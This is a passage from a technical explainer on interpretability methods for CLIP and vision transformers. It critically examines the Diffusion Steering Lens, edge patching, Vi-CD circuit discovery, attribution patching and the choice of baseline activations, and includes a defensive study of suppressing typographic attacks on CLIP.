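Takatsuki and colleagues chose $\alpha = 100$ because it worked. Their equations also suggest why it works. Write $\delta = x - x^*$ for the difference between the submodule's two outputs, and $x^*_L$ for the final residual stream of the noise run. Since every later submodule keeps its old output, the final stream in the steered run is

$$x^*_L + \alpha\delta$$

Write $c(v)$ for a vector $v$ with its mean subtracted and $\mathrm{sd}(v)$ for the standard deviation of its entries. The final normalisation then gives

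$$\mathrm{LN}(x^*_L + \alpha\delta) = \gamma \odot \frac{c(x^*_L) + \alpha\, c(\delta)}{\mathrm{sd}(x^*_L + \alpha\delta)} + \beta$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are the learned scale and offset. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $\alpha$ gives

$$\gamma \odot \frac{c(x^*_L)/\alpha + c(\delta)}{\mathrm{sd}(x^*_L/\alpha + \delta)} + \beta$$

As $\alpha$ grows, both terms that contain the noise run's stream shrink towards zero, and the expression approaches $\mathrm{LN}(\delta)$. For large $\alpha$, the decoder's input therefore depends almost entirely on the direction of $\delta$.

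To see how quickly this happens, suppose that $x^*_L$ has length 50, that $\delta$ has length 2, and that the two are at right angles. The lengths are invented for illustration. The cosine between the steered stream and $\delta$ is

$$\frac{2\alpha}{\sqrt{50^2 + (2\alpha)^2}}$$

| $\alpha$ | Length of $\alpha\delta$ | Cosine with $\delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 200 | 0.97 |

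At $\alpha = 1$, the decoder would output the noise image almost unchanged, which is consistent with the noisy images that Takatsuki and colleagues saw at low values of $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 100$, its output shows almost nothing but $\delta$.

However, the picture does not show how large the contribution is. If another head's $\delta$ has the same direction but ten times the length, its cosine at $\alpha = 100$ is 0.9997 instead of 0.97, and the two pictures should look nearly the same, even though the second head moves the residual stream ten times as far in the unmodified model. A vivid picture of a dog therefore means that the head's direct contribution points towards something the decoder renders as a dog, but the head may still have almost no influence on the embedding.

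The size of a contribution still affects the picture when the contribution is very weak. At $\alpha = 100$, the cosine is 0.71 if $\delta$ has length 0.5, but only 0.20 if it has length 0.1, in which case most of the picture would come from the noise run. A picture can therefore be indistinct because the contribution is weak or because the decoder cannot render it.

### The role of the baseline

Diffusion Lens would also decode the limit $\mathrm{LN}(\delta)$ if it were given $x - x^*$ in place of $x$. For large $\alpha$, the two lenses therefore differ only in that the Diffusion Steering Lens subtracts the submodule's output on noise. If a head writes the same constant part on noise as on photographs, the subtraction removes it, and the part that depends on the image is no longer added to a vector five times its length.

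Freezing contributes less to the improvement than the method's description suggests. Each later submodule reads a normalised copy of the residual stream, so its output stays within a fixed bound however large $\alpha$ becomes, while the steered difference grows without bound. Even if the later submodules were not frozen, their responses would matter less as $\alpha$ grew, and the image would still approach $\delta$.

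At $\alpha = 100$ the later submodules' responses might still matter a little. Suppose that in the example they add a vector of length 50 at right angles to the other two. The cosine with $\delta$ then drops from 0.97 to 0.94. The drop would be larger for a weaker head, because the responses need not shrink in proportion to the head's output. Freezing is still the right way to measure a direct contribution, but a multiplier this large also removes much of the responses' influence.

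Researchers could test how much the subtraction explains by decoding $\mathrm{LN}(x - x^*)$ with no steering and no third run, and comparing the pictures with those from the full method. Takatsuki and colleagues compare their lens only with Diffusion Lens applied to the unsubtracted output, so their results don't separate the effects of subtraction, steering and freezing. They also don't report the lengths of $\delta$ and $x^*_L$, which would show how close $\alpha = 100$ comes to the limit. If the simpler version worked as well, two ordinary forward passes would be enough to produce the same pictures.

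The subtraction also determines what the image shows. With Gaussian noise as the baseline, $\delta$ is the difference between a head's response to this photograph and its response to noise, so it includes anything the head would write for every photograph but not for noise.

### Ablating heads with similar pictures

Takatsuki and colleagues tested the lens in two experiments. In the first, they hypothesized that heads whose pictures resemble the input matter more to the output. For each head, they measured the cosine similarity between its picture and the input image. They then ablated the head and measured how far the model's image embedding moved, again by cosine similarity. They repeated this with the pictures from Diffusion Lens.

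The plotted results come from photographs with a flower pasted on. With the Diffusion Steering Lens, ablating heads whose pictures looked more like the input tended to move the embedding further. With the older Diffusion Lens, the points were closer together and the relation was weaker. This would be expected if a constant part dominates Diffusion Lens's pictures, since heads whose pictures all look alike cannot differ much in their similarity to the input.

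Takatsuki and colleagues describe both relations as correlations but give no correlation coefficients, so readers have to judge the strength of the relation from a scatter plot. Many heads do not fit the relation. For some, the picture was very similar to the input, yet ablating the head hardly changed the embedding. The paper attributes this to the Hydra effect, in which later components compensate for an ablated one.

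The paper's explanation relies on compensation, which is possible only if later submodules recompute their outputs after the ablation. The paper does not state whether they did, or what value replaced the ablated output. If later submodules did recompute their outputs, the experiment measured total effects, while the lens is supposed to show direct contributions, so the picture of a head that doesn't fit the relation isn't necessarily misleading.

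The lens hides the size of each contribution, and differences in size could produce the same scatter without any compensation. Suppose the photograph's final stream has length 50, and two heads each write a vector at right angles to the rest of it, one of length 2 and the other of length 20. Suppose too that both heads write nothing on noise, so these vectors are also their $\delta$. Removing the shorter vector lowers the cosine similarity with the original stream by 0.0008, while removing the longer one lowers it by about 0.08, about a hundred times as much. If the two vectors point in the same direction, the lens produces nearly the same picture for both.

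Repeating the ablations with later submodules frozen would distinguish between these explanations without further runs of the encoder. Compensation would be the better explanation if the exceptions disappeared. If they remained, size would be the more likely cause, and multiplying each picture's similarity by the length of its $\delta$ might predict the ablation effects better than similarity alone.

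A drop in cosine similarity also does not show that the embedding got worse. The heads whose removal improved retrieval in Lin and colleagues' experiments would count as important by this measure too.

### Removing a pasted flower

The second experiment tested whether the pictures can identify heads that carry information about a particular object. Takatsuki and colleagues pasted a flower onto ImageNet photographs and made a picture for each head. They then asked LLaVA-NeXT, a model that answers questions about images, whether each picture's main subject was a clearly visible flower, ignoring small, blurry or background ones. They ablated the heads for which the answer was yes, one after another, from the last layer to the first. If those heads carry information about the flower, ablating them should move the image's embedding back towards that of the original photograph.

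They compared the outcome with two other ways of choosing heads. The first was modelled on ACDC, an algorithm that searches for circuits by removing parts of a model one at a time. This method ablated a head if doing so brought the embedding closer to the original photograph's embedding without lowering its similarity to the flower image's embedding by more than a set threshold. The second method chose heads at random from those whose pictures had received a "no", taking as many from each layer as they had picked using the lens. They repeated the random choice 50 times.

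Ablating the heads chosen with the lens restored the embedding almost as effectively as ablating those chosen by the ACDC-like method, and consistently more effectively than ablating randomly chosen heads. Takatsuki and colleagues ran the same comparison with a clock, a car, a Santa and a fence, and reported similar results.

This is better evidence than the scatter plot. The ACDC-like method needs the original photograph, because it compares every ablation with that photograph's embedding. The heads found with the lens worked nearly as well, though the lens uses only the image with the flower and the word "flower". Matching the random sets layer by layer is also a good control, since otherwise the lens's heads might have outperformed them merely because more came from the last few layers.

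Both comparisons are weaker tests than they appear, though. Takatsuki and colleagues describe the ACDC-like selection as theoretically optimal, but a method that tests heads one at a time in a fixed order can miss combinations. If two heads both write the flower and the embedding hardly changes until both are removed, such a method may keep both. The random sets exclude every head whose picture shows a flower. That is a fair way to compare heads with and without flower pictures, but sets drawn from all the heads in a layer would sometimes have included useful ones and so done better.

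Two obvious comparisons are missing. Diffusion Lens was tested only in the first experiment, so the second doesn't measure how much the new lens improves on it. Takatsuki and colleagues also didn't try choosing heads by the dot product between their direct contributions and the text embedding of a word such as "flower". Generating pictures for all 768 heads takes 19,200 diffusion steps per photograph, plus 768 questions to LLaVA-NeXT, whereas the dot products take almost no computation once the encoder has run. The extra computation is worthwhile when a researcher doesn't know what to look for, but here the object was known in advance.

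The description of this experiment doesn't suggest that later submodules were frozen during the ablations, so the ablations may have measured total effects rather than direct ones. The two differ little for heads near the end of the model. Because the lens has trouble producing pictures for early layers, late heads may well have made up most of the selection. If so, the experiment could succeed without testing whether the lens separates direct from indirect contributions. Early heads would provide a better test, because their direct and total effects can differ widely.

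### What the decoder adds

Takatsuki and colleagues acknowledge that steering may change the content of a representation and that the decoder can introduce artefacts. Both problems arise from using a generator of whole images to draw a fragment. An ordinary image embedding is a sum of hundreds of contributions, and Kandinsky was trained to generate complete scenes from such sums, so it still generates a complete scene when given the direction of a single contribution. If a head contributes only something like "striped animal", the image will probably show a particular animal in a particular place, and most of those details will come from the decoder.

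Dell'Erba and Bagdanov (2025), in *Training-Free Diffusion Priors for Text-to-Image Generation via Optimization-based Visual Inversion*, used the same decoder and CLIP model to generate images from text without the trained network that normally converts a text embedding into an image embedding. Giving the text embedding directly to the decoder worked surprisingly well. The pictures were less realistic than those from a trained converter, but they scored 0.457 on a benchmark that checks for the objects and properties named in a prompt, compared with 0.410 for the converter. The decoder can evidently make a recognisable picture from a vector unlike the embedding of any photograph. The lens depends on this ability, but it also means that a clear picture is not evidence that the vector resembles anything CLIP normally produces.

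In another of their experiments, a strong penalty pulled the embeddings towards the average embedding of 40,000 photographs, and the decoder drew a generic room whatever the prompt was. Dell'Erba and Bagdanov think this is probably what the average embedding looks like. A head whose picture shows an unremarkable interior may therefore have written nothing specific. A researcher can check for such defaults by decoding the average embedding and the noise image's embedding and comparing the results with the heads' pictures.

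Colour can also come from the decoder. Kandinsky takes a second, "negative" embedding, which the diffusion process steers away from. When Dell'Erba and Bagdanov set this embedding to zeros, their pictures had a strong violet cast, which a different negative embedding removed. A tint shared by many heads' pictures could have a similar cause. The random starting noise also affects the picture. Toker and colleagues generated four images per prompt from different starting noise. Doing the same for each head would help, because details that change between pictures cannot come from the head.

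Weak pictures from early layers are harder to interpret, because the lens may be failing there or the early heads may contribute little directly, as the averaging experiments on other CLIP models suggest. Any information from an early head that only later submodules use would be absent from that head's picture, but could appear in the pictures of the later heads that use it. Takatsuki and colleagues propose visualising the patch tokens to learn more about early processing. They also plan to check whether the pictures agree with the text descriptions of CLIP's heads, which would be a useful test because the text method involves neither steering nor a diffusion decoder.

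The lens also needs a generator that accepts the encoder's embeddings. Kandinsky 2.2 provides one for ViT-bigG/14, the only encoder that Takatsuki and colleagues examined. Most image classifiers have no such generator, and training one would remove the method's main practical advantage. Even with one, the results may not apply to those models, because vision transformers trained on ImageNet spread their direct contributions over many more layers than CLIP does.

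## Tracing indirect contributions through particular connections

A submodule's indirect contribution is the sum of the responses of all later submodules, so responses with opposite signs can cancel. Suppose a head writes 0 on the corrupted image and 2 on the clean one. A head in a later block reads this output and writes half of it. An MLP after both heads writes −0.4 times the sum of their outputs. The score is the total of what all three write.

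Denoising the first head makes the later head write 1 and the MLP write $-0.4 \times 3 = -1.2$, so the score rises by $2 + 1 - 1.2 = 1.8$. The direct contribution is 2, so the indirect contribution is −0.2. The later head's 1 and the MLP's −1.2 nearly cancel, so the indirect contribution alone makes it seem that the first head has little effect on later submodules.

Patching a single connection separates the two responses. A connection (called an edge in papers on circuits) carries the output of one submodule, the sender, to the input of one later submodule, the receiver. The researcher gives the sender's clean output to one receiver and leaves its corrupted output in place for all the others.

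| Where the clean output goes | Later head writes | MLP writes | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Later head only | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| MLP only | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Everywhere | 1 | −1.2 | 1.8 |

The effects through the later head and the MLP, 0.6 and −0.8, add up to the indirect contribution of −0.2. The sum is exact only because everything in the example is linear. The 0.6 combines two routes, since the later head raises the score by 1 directly and lowers it by 0.4 through the MLP. Patching a connection determines where a route starts and which submodule it reaches first, but not which path it takes from there.

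### Mixing clean and corrupted inputs

Every submodule reads a sum of earlier outputs, so a researcher can choose between the clean and the corrupted version of each term. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues write the patched input to a receiver $v$ as

$$\mathrm{in}_v = \sum_{u} \big(\, i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde x) \,\big)$$

The sum runs over everything that writes to the residual stream before $v$, including the embedded image. Sender $u$ writes $r_u(x)$ on the clean image and $r_u(\tilde x)$ on the corrupted one. The switch $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the researcher has chosen the connection from $u$ to $v$, and 0 otherwise. The model performs the clean run when every switch is 1 and the corrupted run when every switch is 0. Measuring a direct contribution means changing only the switch between one submodule and the final output.

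Read literally, the formula sends saved clean outputs along the chosen connections. This would make a search for circuits pointless, because the final output is a sum of what all the submodules write, so choosing only the connections into the final output would reproduce the clean answer exactly, with no connections between submodules. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) uses nearly the same formula for language models but specifies that a chosen connection carries what the sender computes in the current pass. If the sender's input is partly corrupted, the corruption affects its output too, so a late head can supply the right answer only if the circuit also includes the connections that feed it.

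A connection in this formula is narrower than in Wang and colleagues' path patching, where a connection between two heads also includes any MLPs between them. Here, each MLP is a separate receiver with its own switches.

### Second-order effects of CLIP's neurons

Averaging out the MLPs' direct contributions barely affects CLIP's accuracy, so the MLPs must contribute to it mostly through later submodules. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) measures some of these indirect contributions, those that flow from a single neuron (a hidden unit in an MLP) through exactly one later attention head to the image embedding.

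When neuron $n$ in layer $\ell$ has activation $p_i$ at token $i$, it adds $p_i w$ to that token's residual stream, where $w$ is a fixed vector of weights. A later head $h$ in layer $\ell'$ averages over tokens with attention weights $a_i^{\ell',h}$ and applies its own matrix $W^{\ell',h}$ before writing to the class token. Setting layer normalisation aside, the neuron's second-order effect is

$$\phi_n^\ell = \sum_{\ell' > \ell} \sum_{h} \sum_{i} \big(p_i\, a_i^{\ell',h}\big)\,\big(P\, W^{\ell',h}\, w\big)$$

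where $P$ is CLIP's final projection. The first bracket depends on the image, while the second depends only on the weights. Each combination of $\ell'$ and $h$ corresponds to one connection, from the neuron to one later head, so the formula sums over connections and could also report them separately. All the activations and attention weights come from one ordinary forward pass. The experiments include layer normalisation by reusing its saved scale, as in the earlier decomposition of CLIP's direct contributions.

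Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the effects of all the neurons in a layer with their averages over about 5,000 images, then measured ImageNet accuracy. In ViT-B-32, which has 12 layers, accuracy fell most for layers 8 to 10, just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects. A single neuron's effect mattered for fewer than 2% of images. Replacing it with its average on all the other images hardly changed accuracy, but doing so on just the 100 images where it was largest lowered accuracy considerably.

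They also compared second-order effects with the result of changing the neurons during the forward pass and letting later layers respond. They call this result the indirect effect, but it is a total effect because it covers every route to the output. For layer 9, the two measurements differed greatly.

| Effect averaged out | Accuracy afterwards | Variance along one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 52.3% | 11.0% |
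| Second-order | 29.6% | 48.2% |

Removing one family of routes therefore does more damage than removing all of them. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the difference to self-repair, since later layers can compensate only for changes made during the forward pass. The 29.6% measures how much the embedding relies on these routes in a normal run, and the 52.3% is a measure of what the model can still do without the neurons.

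The last column of the table shows why they prefer the second-order measure. A neuron's effects on different images lie largely along one direction in CLIP's embedding space, and approximating each effect by that direction barely reduced accuracy. They could therefore describe a neuron with a short list of texts, though these often named unrelated things. For example, one neuron pushed the embedding towards both "yacht" and "cabriolet".

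To test the descriptions, they wrote prompts from them for an image generator, aiming to produce pictures that CLIP would misclassify. For dogs and deer, CLIP misclassified 22.7% of the pictures based on second-order descriptions, compared with 6.3% when the descriptions came from total effects and 0.3% when they came from random neurons. For four other pairs of classes, the rate with second-order descriptions was only 5% to 8%, but still higher than with the alternatives.

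The formula holds attention weights fixed, so it leaves out how a neuron can change where a later head attends by changing that head's queries and keys. It also leaves out routes through other MLPs. In the larger ViT-L-14, averaging out a layer's second-order effects had less impact, and the impact was spread over more layers.

### Searching for a class circuit with Vi-CD

Żukowska and colleagues instead keep every route and search for the few connections that the model needs to recognise one class. Their method, Vi-CD, adapts ACDC, the pruning algorithm that *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced for language models.

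1. Collect 128 images of a class, such as zebras, that the model classifies correctly. For each, take a corrupted counterpart in which software has cut out the object and filled the gap with background.
2. List every connection between the embedded image, the heads, the MLPs and the final output. Start with all of them switched to clean.
3. Switch one connection to corrupted and measure the change in the target logit difference.
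4. If the change is smaller than a set threshold, leave the connection corrupted. Otherwise switch it back.
5. Move on to the next connection, keeping all earlier cuts in place, until every connection has had a turn.
6. Run the model with only the surviving connections clean, and measure how often it still recognises the class.

If every head were a separate receiver, step 2 would produce a very long list, with 11,611 connections for a model the size of ViT-Base. Counting each head's query, key and value as separate receivers would bring the total to 32,491, the figure Hanna and colleagues give for GPT-2 small, which has the same layout. Vi-CD keeps the heads as separate senders but gives each block one attention-input node, which receives the residual stream for all 12 heads. Sharing this node divides the number of connections into attention by 12, from 10,440 to 870, and leaves 2,041 connections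 in all.

The simplification makes the circuits less specific. If one head in a block needs the output of an earlier MLP, the circuit has to supply that output to all 12 heads. The circuit therefore shows which heads send information onwards but not which heads use it. The list also has no separate connections for different parts of the image.

Żukowska and colleagues tested Vi-CD on a ViT-B trained on ImageNet and on OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. They set the threshold separately for each class, aiming to keep over 80% of the original performance. On ViT-B, the circuits kept near-perfect accuracy with fewer than 10% of the connections, or about 200. The best competing method, EAP-IG, needed roughly ten times as many for comparable accuracy. Similar classes had similar circuits. The circuit for Pembroke corgis shared many more connections with the one for Cardigan corgis than with the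 one for revolvers. The revolver circuit resembled the circuits for rifles.

Accuracy in step 6 is measured only on images of the target class. A circuit that output "zebra" for every picture would score 100%, so high accuracy shows that the surviving connections are enough to produce the answer, but not that they distinguish zebras from anything else. In another experiment, which partly addresses this problem, Żukowska and colleagues merged the circuits of two classes and found that the merged circuit could tell the classes apart without any further search.

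### Steering the circuit behind typographic attacks

CLIP can recognize text in images, which makes it vulnerable to typographic attacks. If someone writes "espresso" across a photograph of a dog, the model may classify the image as "espresso". To find the responsible circuit, Żukowska and colleagues ran Vi-CD with the photograph with writing as the clean image, since it has the content of interest, and the original photograph as the corrupted image.

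They then used the circuit to suppress the attack. For each sender in the circuit, they averaged the difference between its outputs with and without the lettering, after scaling the outputs to the same length. This gives a direction $v_p$ for each image patch $p$. When the model processes a new image, the method measures how far the sender's output $h_p$ points in that direction and subtracts that part:

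$$h_p^{\text{steered}} = h_p - \alpha \max(0, c_p)\, v_p, \qquad c_p = \frac{h_p \cdot v_p}{\lVert v_p \rVert^2}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the steering. Because of the maximum with zero, the method leaves an output unchanged if it points away from the lettering direction. The table shows results before and after steering, averaged over 13 words on which the attack worked well.

| | Large text | Small text | Text along the border |
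|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 39.1% → 2.8% | 39.4% → 1.6% | 39.5% → 3.1% |
| Accuracy on lettered images | 34.7% → 50.0% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% |
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 57.0% → 55.8% | 57.1% → 55.7% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

Żukowska and colleagues report results at the steering strength that cuts attack success by 90%, so they largely chose the size of the drop in the first row. The informative result is the loss of ordinary accuracy, which is 1.2 points for large text and 7.2 points for text along the border.

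Steering the same number of random connections lowered attack success much less for a similar loss of accuracy. Strongly steering connections outside the circuit, up to the middle layers, raised attack success. These controls support the claim that the circuit carries information about the lettering, but they are better evidence about the senders than about the exact connections, because the method computes one set of directions per sender, regardless of the receiver.

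Random connections did better in another test, where the attack added words for weapons to captions. Steering was meant to stop CLIP from matching those captions to harmless images. Steering weapon circuits reduced the share of successful attacks from 11.68% to about 5%, but steering random connections reduced it to about 9%, so nearly half of the improvement did not depend on finding the right circuit.

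### Estimating every connection from one gradient

Vi-CD has to patch each connection at least once, so with 2,041 connections and 128 images, it must process at least about 261,000 patched images for one class. Attribution patching approximates the effects of patching with much less computation. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed treating the model as linear near one of the two runs. A gradient then gives the slope of the output with respect to each activation, and multiplying the slope by the change in the activation estimates the effect of patching it.

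Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied this to connections and called the method edge attribution patching (EAP). For a loss $L$, such as the negative of the logit difference, the estimated effect of corrupting the connection from $u$ to $v$ is

$$\hat\Delta_{uv} = \big(r_u(\tilde x) - r_u(x)\big)^{\top}\, \nabla_{\mathrm{in}_v} L(x)$$

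The bracketed term is the change in the sender's output, and the gradient measures how sensitive the loss is to the receiver's input. Two forward passes provide the changes for all senders, and one backward pass provides the gradients for all receivers. Each connection's score is then the dot product of its sender's change and its receiver's gradient. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes how, for language models, this replaces one forward pass per connection with a small constant number of passes. Nanda estimated a 30,000-fold speed-up for patching every head at every position of a 100-token text in GPT-2 XL.

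The estimate is inaccurate where the model is nonlinear. Suppose a bypass contributes −1 on both images, a head writes 2 on the clean image and 0 on the corrupted one, and a later MLP outputs $0.5 \cdot \max(0, z)$, where $z$ is the sum of the two contributions. Corrupting the connection from the head to the MLP moves $z$ from 1 to −1 and the MLP's output from 0.5 to 0, a change of −0.5. The slope at the clean end is 0.5, so the estimate is $-2 \times 0.5 = -1$, twice the true effect. The slope at the corrupted end is 0, so an estimate made there would be 0.

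EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues introduced, reduces this error by averaging gradients over several blends of the two inputs:

$$\hat\Delta_{uv}^{\mathrm{IG}} = \big(r_u(\tilde x) - r_u(x)\big)^{\top}\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{\mathrm{in}_v} L\Big(\tilde x + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - \tilde x)\Big)$$

Here $x$ and $\tilde x$ are the embedded inputs. With $m = 5$ and a head whose output grows in equal steps, $z$ in the example takes the values −0.6, −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1. The slopes are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which average 0.3, so the estimate is −0.6. This is much closer to −0.5, but takes about five times as much computation as a single gradient.

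In language models, the approximation is crude but often useful. Syed and colleagues found an $R^2$ of only 0.27 between EAP's scores and the effects of real patching in a small model, but EAP still matched hand-made circuits better than ACDC did overall. Hanna and colleagues found larger problems when they tested whether circuits in GPT-2 small could do their tasks alone. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits failed completely until they had 1,000 connections, because EAP missed an essential connection from the input to the first MLP. EAP-IG's circuits equalled or beat EAP's on all six tasks.

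Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced the error in language models mainly to the way later layers respond to a patch. If $\delta$ is the change in an activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to it, the largest part of the error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^{\top} H\, \delta$$

Calculating this term takes about three times as much compute as a backward pass, and the term can be used both to flag unreliable scores and to correct them. The curvature of the patched component alone doesn't work for this, because it was 2 to 66 times smaller than the curvature of the whole network and almost uncorrelated with it.

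On vision transformers, Żukowska and colleagues found EAP barely better than cutting connections at random. EAP-IG did better but remained far behind Vi-CD, and using 3, 5 or 10 steps made little difference. This is probably partly because removing the main object from a photograph changes many patches at once, a bigger change than swapping one name in a sentence. Nanda found the approximation good for single heads but bad for large activations, such as the whole residual stream or the output of the first MLP.

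The comparison does not isolate the error of the gradients, however, because the methods also select connections differently. EAP and EAP-IG score each connection once, in an otherwise intact model, and keep those with the highest scores. Vi-CD tests each connection after making all its earlier cuts. If two connections do the same job, cutting either one from the intact model changes little, so both score low and may be removed. Once Vi-CD has cut one, the other becomes necessary, so Vi-CD keeps it. Actually patching each connection in the intact model and keeping those with the highest scores would show how much of Vi-CD's advantage comes from exact measurement rather than from testing connections in sequence. Hanna and colleagues included such a baseline for GPT-2 small, and it did not always beat EAP-IG, so exact measurement alone may not account for a tenfold difference.

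Syed and colleagues recommend using EAP to discard most connections and then ACDC to examine the rest. That works only if EAP rarely discards important connections. EAP was close to random on vision transformers, so EAP-IG or a corrected estimate like Zhang and Wang's would be a safer first stage for them, but no published work has tested either in that role on images.

### Redundant circuits or an unstable search

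Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search 20 times per class, each time with a different sample of 128 images, and did not get the same circuit twice. They measured agreement by the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The similarity was typically between 0.6 and 0.8. At 0.7, two circuits of 200 connections each share about 165, and each has about 35 that the other lacks.

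They interpret the differences as genuine redundancy. If several overlapping sets of connections can each perform the task, there is no single correct circuit, and a search will return one of several. This is plausible given evidence from language models, where Andersen and colleagues found that a circuit obtained by pruning outperformed the path-patching circuit for the same task, even though it lacked some of that circuit's heads.

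Other results in the same paper suggest that the search is unstable. Agreement between runs rose steadily as the sample grew from 8 to 128 images, as we would expect if noisy measurements from small samples push connections across the threshold by chance. Redundancy in the model, by contrast, doesn't depend on the number of images used. Connections that start at attention heads were the least stable, while 34.5% of connections appeared in at least 90% of the runs for a class.

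The two explanations can also combine. If connections A and B do the same job, a search that always tests A first will always cut A and keep B, so redundancy alone does not make the runs differ. But if A's effect is close to the threshold, the search will keep A on some samples and cut B instead. Żukowska and colleagues acknowledge that small differences of this kind can compound as the search goes on.

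Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, treat instability as a fault to remove, although two of them are also among the authors of Vi-CD. Their procedure can be wrapped around any search method. It deletes each image from the sample with probability $p_{\text{del}}$, runs the search on what is left, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component enters the circuit if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, and stays out if it is absent from more than that share. For anything in between, the procedure abstains, which also leaves the component out. With 99.9% confidence, the decisions to include or exclude would survive any

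$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

changes to the original sample, where one change means adding, removing or swapping an image.

For images, Anani and colleagues usually set $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, which gives $r = 1$. Vi-CD's repeated runs replaced up to 128 images, far more than this guarantee covers. Stronger guarantees require deleting more images, and $r = 59$, the largest value Anani and colleagues report, requires $p_{\text{del}} = 0.99$, which would leave about one image per run from a sample of 128. The guarantees in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) hold over continuous ranges of inputs and patched values, but they don't address whether a new sample of images would produce a different circuit.

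More relevantly, the circuits got smaller and more accurate when Anani and colleagues left out the unstable components. If those components had been interchangeable, each appearing in about half of the runs, the procedure would have dropped all of them and the circuit should have failed. In ResNet-101, a convolutional network, the circuits without unstable components recognised their own class in 95% of ImageNet images with a third of the channels, while the ordinary circuits reached 83% with 70% of the channels. For the class "digital watch", the dropped channels responded mostly to hands and wrists, and the stable ones to watch faces.

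This counts against the redundancy explanation, but only weakly. The tests on images, including one on a vision transformer, ranked individual channels or neurons by independent scores. Two interchangeable neurons would both score highly and both be kept, whereas a sequential search would keep only one. Anani and colleagues tested connections only in GPT-2, also chosen by independent scores. Their accuracy measure is also generous, because it tests each circuit only on images of its own class. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually difficult photographs, the intact ResNet-101 was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%, so the circuits are evidently biased towards their own classes.

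The 20 circuits per class that Żukowska and colleagues found would allow a more direct test. They identified the connections that appear in every run and showed that these cores overlap more between similar classes, but did not report how well a core classifies images by itself. If the core is as accurate as the full circuits, the connections that vary between runs are mostly noise. If the core fails while each full circuit succeeds, each circuit must need some of its varying connections, though different sets of them can suffice. Testing each circuit on the images used to find the others would also help, because overlap is a poor guide to whether circuits are interchangeable. For one pair of language tasks that Hanna and colleagues studied, the two circuits had a node overlap of 0.58, but one recovered 61% of the performance on the second task while the other recovered only 20% on the first.

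## Choosing the replacement activation

A submodule's direct contribution depends on the difference between its output on the image under study, $s$, and the replacement output, $s'$. At a saved scale $\sigma$, the contribution is $w \cdot (s - s')/\sigma$, so it depends on the replacement as much as on the image.

Suppose an attention head adds 6 to the score for "zebra" when a model processes a photograph of a zebra on a savanna. The head adds 3 of this for any input, 1 for any input with the texture of a photograph, 0.5 for the savanna and 1.5 for the zebra. With these invented numbers, six common replacement activations give six different values for the head's contribution.

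| Replacement | Head adds there | Direct contribution | What the difference includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | 0 | 6.0 | Everything the head writes |
| Output on Gaussian noise | 2.4 | 3.6 | Texture, savanna and zebra, plus the head's reaction to noise |
| Output on a white image | 3.0 | 3.0 | Texture, savanna and zebra |
| Average over many photographs | 4.0 | 2.0 | Savanna and zebra |
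| Output on a horse in a stable | 4.8 | 1.2 | Savanna and zebra, less what a horse shares with a zebra |
| Output on the same photograph with the zebra painted out | 4.5 | 1.5 | Zebra |

All six figures are correct, but only the last isolates the zebra's effect. Because the measure is linear, the difference between any two rows is also a contribution. The head's contribution is 3.0 measured against the white image and 1.5 measured against the photograph with the zebra painted out, so the head adds 1.5 for the empty savanna compared with a white image. Measuring against two replacements can therefore show how much of a head's contribution comes from the object and how much from the scene.

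### How each replacement can mislead

Zero is not a neutral replacement for a head with a large constant output, which may never write anything close to zero. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* repeats the criticism that zero is an arbitrary choice because the model may never have encountered such values in training. If later submodules are frozen, the only harm is that the head's measured contribution includes its constant part, which raises the zebra score equally for every image. If they recompute, they also react to the absence of a constant that was always present during training.

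An average removes the constant part, but it may be a value the head never writes. If a head writes +2 for indoor scenes and −2 for outdoor scenes, its average over an even mix is 0. The average also depends on the dataset. Over photographs of zebras, the head in the earlier example would average close to 6, and its contribution would almost vanish.

Another photograph supplies an activation that the model really produces, but the result then depends on which photograph the researcher picked. Averaging the result over $n$ photographs solves this. For direct contributions, it gives the same answer as a single measurement against the average output $\bar{s}'$:

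$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{w \cdot (s - s'_j)}{\sigma} = \frac{w \cdot (s - \bar{s}')}{\sigma}$$

The shortcut requires the same $\sigma$ throughout, for instance the one saved from the clean run. It fails for total effects because later submodules respond nonlinearly to each replacement, so running many real photographs through the model is worth the extra computation when measuring those effects.

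Gaussian noise has no recognisable content, but it fills every patch with sharp contrasts, which a head may respond to. A white image avoids the contrasts, but a model that has learned about snow or paper may respond to whiteness. Both replacements remove the whole photograph rather than just the zebra, so a head that responds to any outdoor scene can be mistaken for a zebra detector.

### Finding a counterpart for a photograph

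In a language experiment, a researcher can replace one name in a sentence with another and leave every other word alone. Photographs have no equivalent because, as Żukowska and colleagues point out in discussing their circuit search, a vision transformer spreads an object over many patch embeddings, so there is no single token to corrupt. Some patches also contain both object and background, and there is no vocabulary of interchangeable patches from which to pick a plausible substitute. A patch copied from another photograph would usually leave visible seams.

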